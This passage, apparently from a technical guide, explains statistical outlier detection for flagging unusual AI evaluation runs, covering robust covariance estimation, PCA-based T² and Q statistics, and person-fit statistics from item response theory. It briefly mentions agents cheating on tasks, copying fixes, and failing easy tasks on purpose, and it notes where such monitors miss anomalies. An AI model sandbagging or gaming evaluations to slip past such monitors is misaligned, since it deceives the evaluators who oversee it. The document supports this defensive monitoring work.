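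*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows masking in real data on 59 Italian wines. With two measurements, malic acid and the amino acid proline, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged only three mild outliers, while a distance based on robust estimates, which resist outliers, clearly flagged eight. The ordinary correlation between the measurements was −0.37 and the robust one was 0.10, so the apparent trend came from the outliers. With all 13 measurements, the ordinary distance flagged no wines and the robust distance clearly separated seven.

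Swamping is the opposite problem, in which outliers distort the estimates so that ordinary runs look extreme. Suppose 40% of a large reference set consists of identical, very distant outliers, and the other runs follow a normal distribution in two features. Each outlier then has a d² of only 1.5. The outliers inflate the estimated variance in the direction that separates them from the other runs. Because they are identical, they add no variance at right angles to that direction, so the estimate there is only 60% of the true variance among ordinary runs. As a result, about 2.4% of the ordinary runs exceed the 99% limit instead of 1%, and none of the outliers do, so the evaluator would read only ordinary transcripts.

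### The minimum covariance determinant

The usual remedy is to estimate the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed part of the data. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method looks for the h runs, out of n, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. For two features, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) explains that, for any number of features, the determinant measures the size of the ellipsoid that encloses most of the runs.

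Checking every possible subset would take far too long, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 runs from 100. FastMCD, an algorithm that Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published in 1999, finds a good approximation as follows:

1. Choose h, which must be at least about half of the reference set.
2. Draw p + 1 runs at random, and compute their mean and covariance.
3. Measure every run's Mahalanobis distance using those estimates, and keep the h closest runs.
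4. Recompute the mean and covariance from those h runs, measure all the distances again, and again keep the h closest. This is the concentration step, or C-step, and it can never increase the determinant.
5. Apply two C-steps to each of many random starts. Take the ten subsets with the smallest determinants, repeat the C-step on each until it stops changing, and keep the best.
6. Multiply the resulting covariance matrix by a correction factor, because the central runs are less spread out than the whole set. For two features and h equal to half the runs, the factor is about 3.3.
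7. Discard the runs that lie beyond the 97.5% chi-squared limit, and compute the final mean and covariance from the rest, with another correction factor.

With a single feature, the determinant is the variance, so we can follow the main steps by hand. Take eleven runs with 16, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23, 25, 200 and 200 tool calls, and let h be 6. Suppose the first random draw consists of the run with 16 calls and one of the runs with 200, which have a mean of 108. The six runs closest to 108 have 20, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 25 calls, with a mean of 21.8 and a variance of 3.8. A C-step replaces the 25 with the 19, which lowers the variance to 2.2, and another C-step changes nothing.

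A different draw, with 19 and 21 calls, leads to the six runs between 18 and 22, which have a mean of 20 and a variance of 2.0. This is the best possible subset, and the algorithm needs many starts because a single draw can miss it, as the first one did. After the correction for keeping only the central runs, both long runs are roughly 50 standard deviations from the mean, so neither can mask the other.

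Small initial draws are more likely to be free of outliers. If 20% of runs are outliers, a draw of three runs contains none about half the time, and a draw of 11 contains none about 9% of the time. With 50 features, a draw needs 51 runs, and only about one draw in 90,000 would contain no outliers. DetMCD, a later algorithm, replaces the random draws with six carefully chosen starting estimates, so it gives the same answer every time. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package, includes both algorithms.

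#### How many outliers the method can resist

The breakdown value of an estimator is the smallest share of the data whose replacement with arbitrary values can make the estimate useless. For the ordinary mean it is 1/n, or a single run. For the MCD it is about (n − h)/n, so keeping half the runs gives a breakdown value of nearly 50%, and keeping three quarters gives about 25%. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) notes that 50% is the highest value possible for estimators of this kind whose results don't depend on the units or on how the analyst combines the features.

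When more than half of the runs misbehave in the same way, as with Opus 4.8 Max's copied fixes, the most tightly clustered half may well consist of misbehaving runs.

Keeping fewer runs makes the estimates less precise when there are no outliers. Hubert and colleagues report that when h is half the runs and there are two features, the estimated variances have an efficiency of 6%, meaning they are about as noisy as ordinary estimates from 6% as many runs. Keeping three quarters of the runs raises the efficiency to 26%. Keeping half and then applying the final reweighting in step 7 raises it to 45.5%, without lowering the breakdown value. With ten features, keeping half and reweighting gives an efficiency of 82%.

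The method needs more than twice as many runs as features, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five times as many. For 50 features, that is over 250 runs. Their own analysis of 59 wines with 13 measurements falls slightly short, at about 4.5 wines per measurement. They also warn that the chi-squared limit often flags too many cases when applied to robust distances, and say an approximation based on the F distribution is better for small samples.

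Features that are usually zero can break the MCD just as they break the MAD. If more than half of the runs had no tool errors, the algorithm can choose a subset with no variation in errors. The covariance matrix of that subset then has a determinant of zero and no inverse. Evaluators should leave such features out and examine them separately.

#### When the ordinary estimates are better

Etherington (2021), in *Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection*, compared the ordinary and robust estimates in simulations of an imaginary species. He defined which temperatures and rainfall suited the species, generated sightings, and tested how well each method recovered those preferences. With clean data, the ordinary estimates did noticeably better with fewer than about 50 sightings, and by 100 the choice made little difference. When he added erroneous sightings, the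 robust estimates did better.

He also simulated biased sampling, in which some suitable climates were over-represented. For such samples he advised keeping a larger share of the data, because the MCD concentrates on whatever is most common. A reference set of runs can be biased in the same way. If most of the runs come from easy tasks, the MCD may fit those and treat sound runs of hard tasks as outliers. An evaluator can reduce this risk by first subtracting each task's usual values, or by choosing a larger h.

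According to Zhang, Song and Dai (2023), in *Fast robust location and scatter estimation*, one C-step takes time roughly proportional to np² + p³, so when there are already many features, doubling them can make it take up to eight times as long. They skip the C-steps and instead rank cases by "depth", a measure of how central each one is. One version looks at the data from many directions and finds the one in which a case has the largest robust z-score. The h deepest cases then replace the MCD subset. In two simulated examples with 4,000 points and two features, the two methods' subsets shared at least 97% of their members.

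### Shrinking the covariance matrix

When there are too many features for the number of runs, an evaluator can ignore the correlations and use only the variances. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) takes this approach and points out that two observations are enough to estimate a variance. But ignoring the correlation gives runs A and B the same d² of 8, which is below the 99% limit, so the evaluator would no longer flag run B.

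Shrinkage is a compromise. It takes a weighted average of the sample covariance matrix, S, and a simple target. A common target is the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, multiplied by the average variance m:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λmI

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. In our example the variances are already 1, so shrinkage only reduces the correlation. With λ = 0.2, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Run A's d² rises slightly, from 4.2 to 4.7, while run B's falls from 80 to 28.6, still far above the limit. Shrinkage mainly affects the directions with the smallest estimated variances, where estimates from a small reference set are least accurate.

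The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses λ by minimising the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* uses it with 302 training samples and 96 features. After shrinkage, the chi-squared limit is only approximate, so the detector's threshold is a high quantile of the training samples' distances.

That choice of threshold is risky. Without shrinkage, the training samples would have an average d² of about 96 and ordinary new samples about 142, assuming normally distributed data. Shrinkage narrows this gap but may not close it, so a threshold based on the training distances can still produce too many false alarms. It is safer to set the threshold using ordinary runs that were not used to estimate the mean or covariance.

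Shrinkage doesn't prevent masking, because the outliers still contribute to S. The minimum regularized covariance determinant (MRCD) combines the two remedies by looking for the h runs whose shrunken covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It works even when there are more features than runs, and Hubert and colleagues say it performs well in simulations with 1,000 dimensions.

### When typical runs form several groups

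So far we have assumed that typical runs form a single cloud around one mean. If they form two separate groups, the overall mean may lie in the empty space between them, and a strange run that falls there will be close to the mean.

If the evaluator knows the groups, the simplest solution is to give each its own mean. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) did this for chatbot requests in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They grouped known requests by purpose and scored each new request by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group mean, using one covariance matrix for all the groups. For a collection with 150 purposes, they trained a language model to recognise the purposes and used its embeddings to compute the distances. This method had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's own confidence.

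The result depended on the embeddings. With an older type of neural network on another collection, the distance scored 0.871, compared with 0.937 for the classifier's confidence. The method also tended to accept unfamiliar requests that resembled familiar ones, such as a request to read a friend's text message when the known purpose was to send one. Evaluation runs are naturally grouped by task, but an agent that cheats on a familiar task may be hard to detect because its run resembles the normal ones.

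If the groups are unknown, the evaluator can estimate them by fitting a mixture of normal distributions, but outliers can distort the groups too. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (Doherty, McNicholas and White, 2025) describes a method that removes the least probable case, refits the mixture and repeats. It then selects the number of removals at which the remaining distances best match the beta distribution. In a simulation with 1,000 ordinary cases and ten outliers, the method identified all ten with no false alarms. It may remove too many cases when the data do not fit the normal mixture well, so the paper also offers a more cautious stopping rule.

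### Detectors that need no covariance matrix

The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour makes no assumption about the shape of the groups, and it did best in Xiao and Fan's tests on text embeddings. It is the better choice when typical runs form irregular clusters or when there are too many features to estimate a covariance matrix. It needs features on comparable scales, and unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it does not adjust for correlations between features, so the evaluator would have to remove them first.

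The choice of k matters because repeated anomalies can also mask one another with this method. If an agent makes nearly the same mistake in five attempts and k = 3, the third-nearest neighbour of each attempt is another copy of the mistake, so all five look ordinary. With k = 5, the fifth-nearest neighbour is outside the group. Doherty and colleagues, who use this distance to remove the most obvious outliers before fitting their mixture, set k to 1% of the sample size by default.

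The local outlier factor works better when some groups are much denser than others. Suppose ordinary runs of an easy task lie about 1 unit apart and those of a hard task about 20 units apart. A run 10 units from the easy group is very unusual for that task, but its nearest-neighbour distance is only half that of an ordinary run of the hard task. The local outlier factor divides the average density around a run's neighbours by the density around the run itself. It is close to 1 for ordinary runs of either task and about 10 for the unusual run. These density estimates are noisy when each group has few runs. If the evaluator knows which task each run belongs to, a separate baseline for each task is simpler.

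Isolation forest finds runs that a few random splits separate from the rest. It works well for a very large table of different kinds of counts because it builds many sets of splits, each from a small sample of the runs, and the features don't need a common scale. But each split uses only one feature, so the method is best at finding values that are extreme on their own. Run B, with a moderately high token count and moderately few tool calls, would typically take several splits to isolate. The Mahalanobis distance is better for unusual combinations like this, if there are enough runs to estimate the correlations.

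## Principal components and what they leave over

The Mahalanobis distance gives each run a single number, which doesn't show whether the run is an extreme version of something familiar or breaks a pattern that other runs follow. It also becomes unreliable when there are many features and few runs. Principal component analysis (PCA) helps with both problems. It replaces the original features with new, uncorrelated ones, sorted from most to least variable, and the evaluator keeps the first few. Each run then has two distances, one within the kept components and one for what those components leave out.

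### Finding the components

A component is a direction in the space of features, which we can write as a vector v of length 1. If S is the covariance matrix, the variance of the runs along that direction is vᵀSv. The direction with the largest variance satisfies Sv = λv for some number λ, so v is an eigenvector of S and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that λ is the variance along v. The second component has the largest variance among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The full procedure is:

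1. Centre the data by subtracting each feature's mean.
2. Scale the data by dividing each feature by its standard deviation.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the result.
4. Find its eigenvectors and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first.
5. Keep the first k eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix P.

Principal components depend on the units of the features, unlike the Mahalanobis distance. *RobPy* warns that without step 2, the features with the largest scale dominate the analysis.

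The two features we used earlier, log tokens and log tool calls, have a correlation of 0.9. Their principal components are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The first component measures how long a run is and accounts for 95% of the variance. The second measures the mismatch between tokens and tool calls.

### Splitting a run into two parts

Let x be a run's feature vector after centring and scaling with the means and standard deviations of the reference set. Its scores on the retained components are t = Pᵀx. The part of x that those components can reproduce is Pt, and the rest is the residual:

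e = x − Pt = (I − PPᵀ)x

The two parts are at right angles, because Pᵀe = Pᵀx − PᵀPt = t − t = 0. Their squared lengths therefore add up to the squared length of x. We can now measure each part separately:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_k²/λ_k

Q = e₁² + … + e_p²

The square root of T² is the score distance, the Mahalanobis distance within the retained components. The square root of Q is the residual distance. T² divides each squared score by the variance of that component's scores, but Q is an unscaled squared length. If the evaluator keeps every component, T² equals the full squared Mahalanobis distance and Q is zero.

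If we keep only the first component, T² and Q distinguish run A, which had many tokens and many tool calls, from run B, which had many tokens but few tool calls. Run A has a T² of 4.2 and a Q of 0, while run B has a T² of 0 and a Q of 8, well above the 99% limit for Q of about 0.66.

T² also needs fewer reference runs than the full distance. With 100 reference runs and 50 features, an ordinary new run had an average d² of about 104 instead of 50. With five components, the same formula gives an average T² of about 5.4 instead of 5. The 5.4 is slightly too low because the formula ignores the error in choosing the components from the same 100 runs.

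An example with three features shows what Q can reveal. Suppose the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 0.04, and we keep two components. A run has scores of 3, 0.5 and 1 on the three components. Then:

T² = 3²/9 + 0.5²/1 = 1.25

Q = 1² = 1

The 99% limit for T² is about 9.2, so the run looks ordinary within the retained components. But its Q is far above the 99% limit of about 0.27. Its third score is five standard deviations from the mean, since the standard deviation in that direction is √0.04 = 0.2. Straight-line distance would miss this, because the run's squared distance from the mean is 10.25, close to the average of 10.04 for ordinary runs.

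The full Mahalanobis distance would also flag the run, because its d² of 26.25 exceeds the limit of 11.3. But it wouldn't show that 25 of the 26.25 came from a direction in which runs rarely vary.

### The four combinations

*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* sorts cases into four types according to whether each distance is large. The table gives each type's statistical name and an example of how it might look in an evaluation.

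| | Low Q | High Q |
|---|---|---|
| Low T² | Regular case: a run of ordinary length, with tokens and tool calls in their usual proportions | Orthogonal outlier: a run of ordinary length in which the agent wrote a lot but hardly used its tools |
| High T² | Good leverage point: a run ten times as long as usual, with everything in proportion | Bad leverage point: a run of 800 messages, nearly all of them apologies that the agent submitted as flags |

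Engineers who monitor factories interpret T² and Q in much the same way. In *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), a high T² means unusual movement within known patterns of variation, while a high Q means that the usual correlations have broken down. A high Q is often a better reason for evaluators to open a transcript than a high T², which may only mean that the task was hard.

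However, Q isn't enough on its own. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that a case can lie arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have a residual of zero, if it lies within the retained components. An agent that uses its whole budget in the usual proportions would be such a case. Statisticians call these points "good" only because they can help fit the components accurately, as *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains.

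Nor is a run in the top left cell necessarily honest, since cheating can leave the counts unchanged.

Using both distances also produces more false alarms. If 1% of ordinary runs exceed each limit and the two distances are independent, about 2% exceed at least one. An evaluator who wants to flag 1% of ordinary runs in total should set each limit at the 99.5th percentile.

### Calculating a limit for Q

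The limits for T² are the beta, F and chi-squared limits from the previous section, with the number of components in place of the number of features. Q needs its own limit because it sums squared scores with different variances. Two common approximations use only the discarded eigenvalues. Let θ₁ be the sum of those eigenvalues, θ₂ the sum of their squares and θ₃ the sum of their cubes. If the residuals follow a multivariate normal distribution, Q has mean θ₁ and variance 2θ₂.

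George Box's approximation, from 1954, treats Q as a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom, multiplied by a constant g. Matching the mean and the variance gives:

g = θ₂/θ₁ and ν = θ₁²/θ₂

An evaluator can also estimate g and ν directly from the Q values of ordinary runs. If those values have mean m and variance s², then g = s²/(2m) and ν = 2m²/s². SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* (2018) uses these estimates when each time point has several observations.

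Jackson and Mudholkar's approximation, from 1979, raises Q to a power that makes its distribution close to a bell curve:

h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²)

Q limit = θ₁ × [1 + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀)

Here z is the matching value from the standard normal distribution, which is 2.33 for a 99% limit. In our example, the only discarded eigenvalue is 0.04, so h₀ is 1/3 and the limit is 0.263. Box's formula, which is exact when only one component is discarded, gives 0.265.

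Both formulas assume normal residuals. Jackson and Mudholkar also assumed a known covariance matrix, which they considered reasonable for many uses in quality control. Evaluators, though, usually estimate the matrix from a limited number of reference runs, and PCA chooses the components that fit those runs best. The reference runs therefore have smaller residuals than new runs, and a limit calculated from those residuals is too low.

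Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000) report in *Standardized Q-statistic for improved sensitivity in the monitoring of residuals in MSPC* that engineers had been using 99.9% limits to keep false alarms down. A better solution is to leave out each reference case in turn, fit the components to the others and calculate the residual of the one left out. Westerhuis and colleagues say 99% limits are sufficient for residuals calculated this way. Leaving cases out corrects for overfitting but not for heavy tails, which require limits set from the data.

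### How many components to keep

Keeping too few components puts ordinary variation into the residual, where it can hide a real anomaly. If we keep only the first component in the three-feature example, the run's Q rises from 1 to 1.25, but the 99% limit rises from 0.27 to about 6.6. The run's T² is 1, so neither distance flags it.

If we keep all three components, no residual is left, and we have to detect the anomaly with T². This works here because we know that the third variance is exactly 0.04. In practice, evaluators have to estimate it, and T² then has the same problem with small variances as the full distance.

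There are several standard rules for choosing k. Tamura and Tsujita, in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, tried four of them on data from 16 sensors in a simulated chemical plant:

| Rule | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Look for a bend in the plot of eigenvalues | 3 |
| Keep eigenvalues above a fixed limit | 5 |
| Keep enough components for 80% of the variance | 8 |
| Add components while they improve predictions on held-out data | 2 |

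These rules use only normal data, so they can't account for which faults the evaluator wants to find. Tamura and Tsujita simulated three sensor faults and found the k that made each one stand out most clearly. For Q, the best values were 4, 12 and 13, and for T² they were 8, 14 and 14. None of the four rules would have given a good k for the second or third fault.

Tamura and Tsujita explain this by the direction of the fault. Q is sensitive to a fault as long as the component closest to it in direction remains in the residual. Once the evaluator keeps that component, the fault disappears from Q and appears in T². They therefore recommend using one more component for T² than for Q, or monitoring many values of k at once if there is enough computing power.

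Several of the models with large k raised false alarms on about 40% of 10,000 normal data points, although their limits were meant to allow 5%. Doubling or tripling the limits brought the rate below 5%, and Tamura and Tsujita say that their choice of k still had an advantage with the higher limits.

Their method needs examples of the faults, which evaluators searching for unknown behaviour don't have. They could plant faults in ordinary runs, as Liu and colleagues did for *TrajAD*, and check which values of k reveal them. Without examples, they can compute Q for several values of k and check whether the same runs rank highest each time.

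### Outliers that bend the components

PCA finds directions of large variance, and a few extreme runs can create one. The first component may then point toward the outliers, which gives them small residuals. Masking can make their T² small too.

*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* shows how outliers can distort ordinary principal components, using an artificial data set of 75 cases with four features each. Fourteen of the cases are planted outliers. Two ordinary components account for 98% of the variance, but 10 of the outliers fall inside the ellipse that should contain 97.5% of ordinary cases, and the estimated mean lies outside the cloud of ordinary cases. Components from the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) put all 14 outliers outside the ellipse.

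The MCD can't handle more features than runs, which rules it out for most embeddings. ROBPCA, a method that Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden published in 2005, avoids this by reducing the number of dimensions first:

1. Rewrite the n runs in at most n − 1 dimensions, which loses no information because n points never span more than that.
2. Project the runs onto many different directions. In each direction, measure every run's distance from a robust centre in robust standard deviations, and record the largest distance for each run.
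3. Keep the h runs with the smallest recorded distances, compute their covariance matrix and choose k from its eigenvalues.
4. Project all the runs onto the first k eigenvectors of that matrix.
5. Apply the MCD to the projected runs, which now have only k features, to get the final centre and components.

According to *Analysis of travel activity determinants using robust statistics* (2017), ROBPCA can withstand the same share of outliers as the MCD, (n − h)/n, wherever they lie.

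The limit for Q also has to be robust. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) describes the usual approach, which assumes that the residual distance raised to the power 2/3 is roughly normally distributed. The analyst estimates the mean and standard deviation of these values with the one-feature MCD, adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean, and raises the result to the power 3/2 to get a limit for the residual distance.

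A study of 180 pieces of archaeological glass shows how much the choice between ordinary and robust components can matter. Each piece had a spectrum of 750 measurements. Ordinary PCA with three components showed no large outliers, but ROBPCA separated pieces 143 to 179 as a group. The researchers later learned that someone had cleaned the detector's window before the last 38 spectra were measured. The outliers were real, but they came from a change in the instrument. Changing the scaffold partway through an evaluation could produce a similar group of strange runs.

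### Which features caused the flag

A contribution plot helps a reviewer decide what to look for in a flagged transcript. It is a bar chart with one bar for each feature. For Q, SAS plots the entries of the residual e, whose squares add up to Q. For T², it plots the entries of PL⁻¹t, where L is the diagonal matrix of the retained eigenvalues.

SAS demonstrates the plots on the average daily delays of nine airlines' flights from the US Midwest over 16 days in February 2007. With three components, T² flagged 13 February, when a severe winter storm hit the region, and Q flagged nothing. Southwest, American, Northwest and Delta contributed most to that day's T² value. Southwest's flights left 51 minutes late on average, but Delta's left only 4 minutes late, less than its average over the period. Delta probably contributed because it was so punctual on a day when several other airlines ran late.

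That pattern looks like a broken correlation, which we would expect to raise Q. The storm day may have failed to raise Q because it was one of the 16 days used to fit the model, so one of the three components could have been partly fitted to that day's data.

Contribution plots can also point to the wrong feature, a problem known as smearing, which follows from the formula for the residual. In our three-feature example, suppose that the discarded component has weights of 0.8 on tokens, −0.6 on tool calls and 0 on errors. A run is ordinary except that its tool calls are 1.67 units too high. Its score on the discarded component is −0.6 × 1.67 ≈ −1, so its residual is −0.8 for tokens, 0.6 for tool calls and 0 for errors. Tokens account for 64% of Q, although the run's token count is normal.

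A run with 1.25 units too few tokens and a normal number of tool calls would have the same residual. With only one discarded component, the plot always has the same proportions, whichever feature changed.

The plot becomes more informative as more components are discarded. Let C = I − PPᵀ, with entries c_ij, and suppose that only feature j changes, by an amount a. The residual of feature i is then a·c_ij. Since C² = C, the squares of the entries in column j add up to c_jj, so feature j must have the largest bar if c_jj is more than one half. In our example, c_jj for tool calls is only 0.36, and tokens have the larger bar when only tool calls change.

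An evaluator can check the diagonal of C before trusting a contribution plot, and compare the run's original counts with the usual values for its task. Contribution plots are of little use for embeddings even without smearing, because a single coordinate rarely means anything to a reader.

### Giving the residual directions different weights

Q weights every discarded direction equally. *SubspaceAD* (2026), which presents a method for finding defects in images, states that plain squared length is the right score if ordinary noise is equally large in all those directions. When that assumption fails, the noisiest directions can dominate the score.

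Suppose two discarded components have variances of 0.5 and 0.01, and a run scores 0 and 0.5 on them. The second score is five standard deviations from the mean, but Q, the sum of the squared scores, is only 0.25, well below its 99% limit of about 3.3. If we divide each squared score by its component's variance before summing, the total is 25, well above the 99% limit of 9.2.

Westerhuis and colleagues tested a simple version of this on a simulated chemical process for making synthetic rubber. They divided each residual by its standard deviation among normal batches. They fitted their model to 48 normal batches and applied it to two new batches with contaminated ingredients. The ordinary Q was above the 95% limit for the more heavily contaminated batch but well below it for the other. The standardised Q was above the limit for both, and just above it for one normal batch. They suggested that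 using the full covariance matrix of the residuals might be even more sensitive.

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) uses reconstruction residuals to detect outliers in medical images. The method trains an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the embeddings that an existing vision model computes from ordinary images. The residual is the difference between an embedding and its reconstruction. The outlier score is the squared Mahalanobis distance of that residual, using the covariance matrix of the residuals from ordinary images.

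They tested it on microscope images of tumour tissue, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The unusual images came from other scanners, from patients with other diseases or, for the X-rays, from children instead of adults. The table shows the average AUROC over five tests.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder residual, weighted by covariance (MaRS) | 0.860 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings, with a separate mean for each class | 0.853 |
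| PCA residual, plain length | 0.850 |
| Autoencoder residual, plain length | 0.816 |

The first and last rows use the same autoencoder, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weighting. On the tissue images, more than 90% of the variance in ordinary images' residuals lay in fewer than a third of the directions. The unusual images stood out most in the other, low-variance directions. The ratio of their squared residuals to those of ordinary images was 1.64 times as large there as in the high-variance directions. The weighting helped because the low-variance directions have almost no influence on the unweighted length of a residual.

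MaRS has a small lead over the other methods. It beat the plain PCA residual by 0.01, and the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than MaRS on two of the five tests. On the skin lesions, where MaRS scored 0.59, no method did much better than chance. Di Salvo and colleagues report that the lead over the Mahalanobis distance is statistically significant, but they count three training runs on each of the five tests as separate comparisons, even though the Mahalanobis result is the same each time.

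Weighting the residual has a further drawback for principal components, because dividing every discarded score by its variance and adding the total to T² gives the full Mahalanobis distance again, with its sensitivity to badly estimated small variances. MaRS's smallest training set had 1,535 images with 384 features each, or about four images per feature. An evaluator with fewer runs per feature could use Westerhuis and colleagues' version, which needs only one standard deviation per feature, or shrink the residuals' covariance matrix.

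### Principal components in language models

No published study appears to have applied T² and Q together to language-model outputs or evaluation transcripts, though some recent work uses related mathematics. *D-Score* (2026) looks for false claims by comparing the sizes of the main directions in a model's activations as it reads a text. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025) applies a version of PCA to changes over time in the embeddings of a person's texts.

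*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes a way to detect harmful prompts from a model's activations, tested on two families of small models with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. The method finds the first principal component of the activations for 200 safe prompts, then measures the angle between that component and the activations for a new prompt. A prompt counts as anomalous if its angle is far from the average for safe prompts, in either direction. The AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary ones was between 0.937 and 0.964 across six versions of the models. Using more than one component made the results worse.

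The angle compares the score on one component with the length of the whole vector, so it combines what T² and Q measure separately. The harmful and ordinary prompts came from different collections, and the detector may have partly relied on differences in style between them. The angles of the harmful prompts varied only about a tenth as much as those of the ordinary ones, as they might if the harmful requests were similarly worded. A prompt is also a single short text, whereas a transcript can contain hundreds of steps.

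The MaRS result also may not carry over to text. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise machine-written text from the embeddings of three language models, then removed some of the principal components. Removing the quarter with the highest variance hurt performance for all three models, while removing components with low or average variance did no harm. The useful information in those embeddings was mostly in the directions that T² covers, and giving extra weight to the low-variance directions might only have added noise. But these classifiers had learned from labelled examples of the difference between human and machine-written text, and an unknown kind of misbehaviour could show up in other directions.

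## Answer patterns that do not fit a model's ability

Sometimes the only data are grades, a list for each model of the tasks it passed and failed. Two models can have the same pass rate when one passed the easy half of the tasks and the other passed the hard half. The model that failed the easy tasks is much stranger. We can detect it the same way we detect a run with a large Q, by comparing the data with a fitted formula's predictions. Here the formula predicts the probability of passing each task, and we usually test a whole model instead of a single run.

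### Predicting each grade

The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to place test-takers and questions on one scale. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes a task is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance rises with ability around that point. If a = 1, a model with θ = 0 has a 90% chance of passing a task with b = −2.2 and a 10% chance of passing one with b = 2.2. Analysts estimate all three parameters from the grades of many models.

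Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tested how well the formula predicts whether 71 language models answer medical exam questions correctly. They estimated the questions' parameters from 80% of the models. They then estimated each remaining model's ability from 80% of the questions and predicted its results on the rest. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time. About one in six was wrong, so a single unexpected grade usually means little.

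The formula also gives each model only one ability score. A model that is strong in one subject and weak in another will seem to fail easy questions and pass hard ones, even though nothing is wrong. To reduce this problem, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each of 11 medical topics. They also dropped questions whose results didn't vary with the rest of their topic, which left 645 of the 1,100.

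### The person-fit statistic

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a pattern of grades is for a test-taker of a given ability. One of the most popular is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams proposed in 1985. Let xᵢ be 1 if the model passed task i and 0 if it failed. The logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern is:

ℓ = Σ [xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

We then subtract the mean of ℓ over all the patterns the model could produce, and divide by the standard deviation:

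l_z = (ℓ − E(ℓ))/SD(ℓ)

The mean is E(ℓ) = Σ [Pᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − Pᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)], and the variance is Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)[ln(Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ))]². A very negative l_z means the pattern is improbable.

Suppose a model's chances of passing four tasks are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Then ℓ has a mean of −1.65 and a standard deviation of 1.22. If the model passes only the two easy tasks, the probability of the pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52, so ℓ is −0.66 and l_z is about +0.8. If it passes only the two hard tasks, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0004, so ℓ is −7.82 and l_z is about −5.1.

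Both patterns have a score of 2 out of 4. If the four tasks have equal discriminations, the estimated ability depends only on the score, so it is also the same for both patterns, and only l_z distinguishes them. A model could produce the second pattern if it had seen the answers to the hard tasks or failed the easy ones on purpose.

### Why four tasks are too few

l_z approximately follows a standard normal distribution when there are many tasks and the ability is known. Our example has four tasks, so there are 16 possible patterns, which give nine different values of l_z. The highest is the +0.8 that we calculated, and it occurs 52% of the time. A standard normal distribution would put about 21% of values above +0.8.

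The probabilities in the lower tail are wrong too. A normal distribution gives values below −5.1 a probability of about one in five million, but passing only the two hard tasks has a probability of one in 2,500. The usual 1% limit of −2.33 would flag 1.7% of honest models. For such a short test, an evaluator can list all the patterns and add up their probabilities.

### Estimating ability from the same answers

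The evaluator has to estimate the model's ability from the same grades used to compute l_z. Because the estimate is fitted to those grades, the answer pattern looks more probable than it would at the true ability. As a result, l_z varies less than a standard normal variable, and the usual limits flag too few models.

Tom Snijders derived a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a simpler formula for it. Let wᵢ = ln(Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)), and let Pᵢ′ be the slope of Pᵢ as ability increases. The corrected variance for long tests is:

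Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − (Σ Pᵢ′wᵢ)²/I

The first term is the variance we used above. The second is the amount by which estimating the ability reduces that variance, where I = Σ (Pᵢ′)²/[Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)] is the test's information about ability.

The correction can be large when most of the tasks are easy for the model. Suppose a test has 100 tasks with a = 1, and the model has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half and a 60% chance for each task in the other. The first term is 23.7 and the second is 13.2, so the uncorrected l_z has a standard deviation of about 0.67 instead of 1. An evaluator who sets the cutoff at −1.645, intending to flag 5% of honest models, would flag only about 0.7% of them. In our four-task example, the second term is zero if the discriminations are equal, because the easy and hard tasks cancel out.

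On short tests, the corrected statistic can instead flag too many honest test-takers. In Sinharay's simulations with 12 questions and a threshold meant to flag 1% of them, a common version flagged 1.7%. His own version, which also used a different estimate of ability, flagged 1.2%. With 72 questions, the two versions flagged 1.3% and 1.1%.

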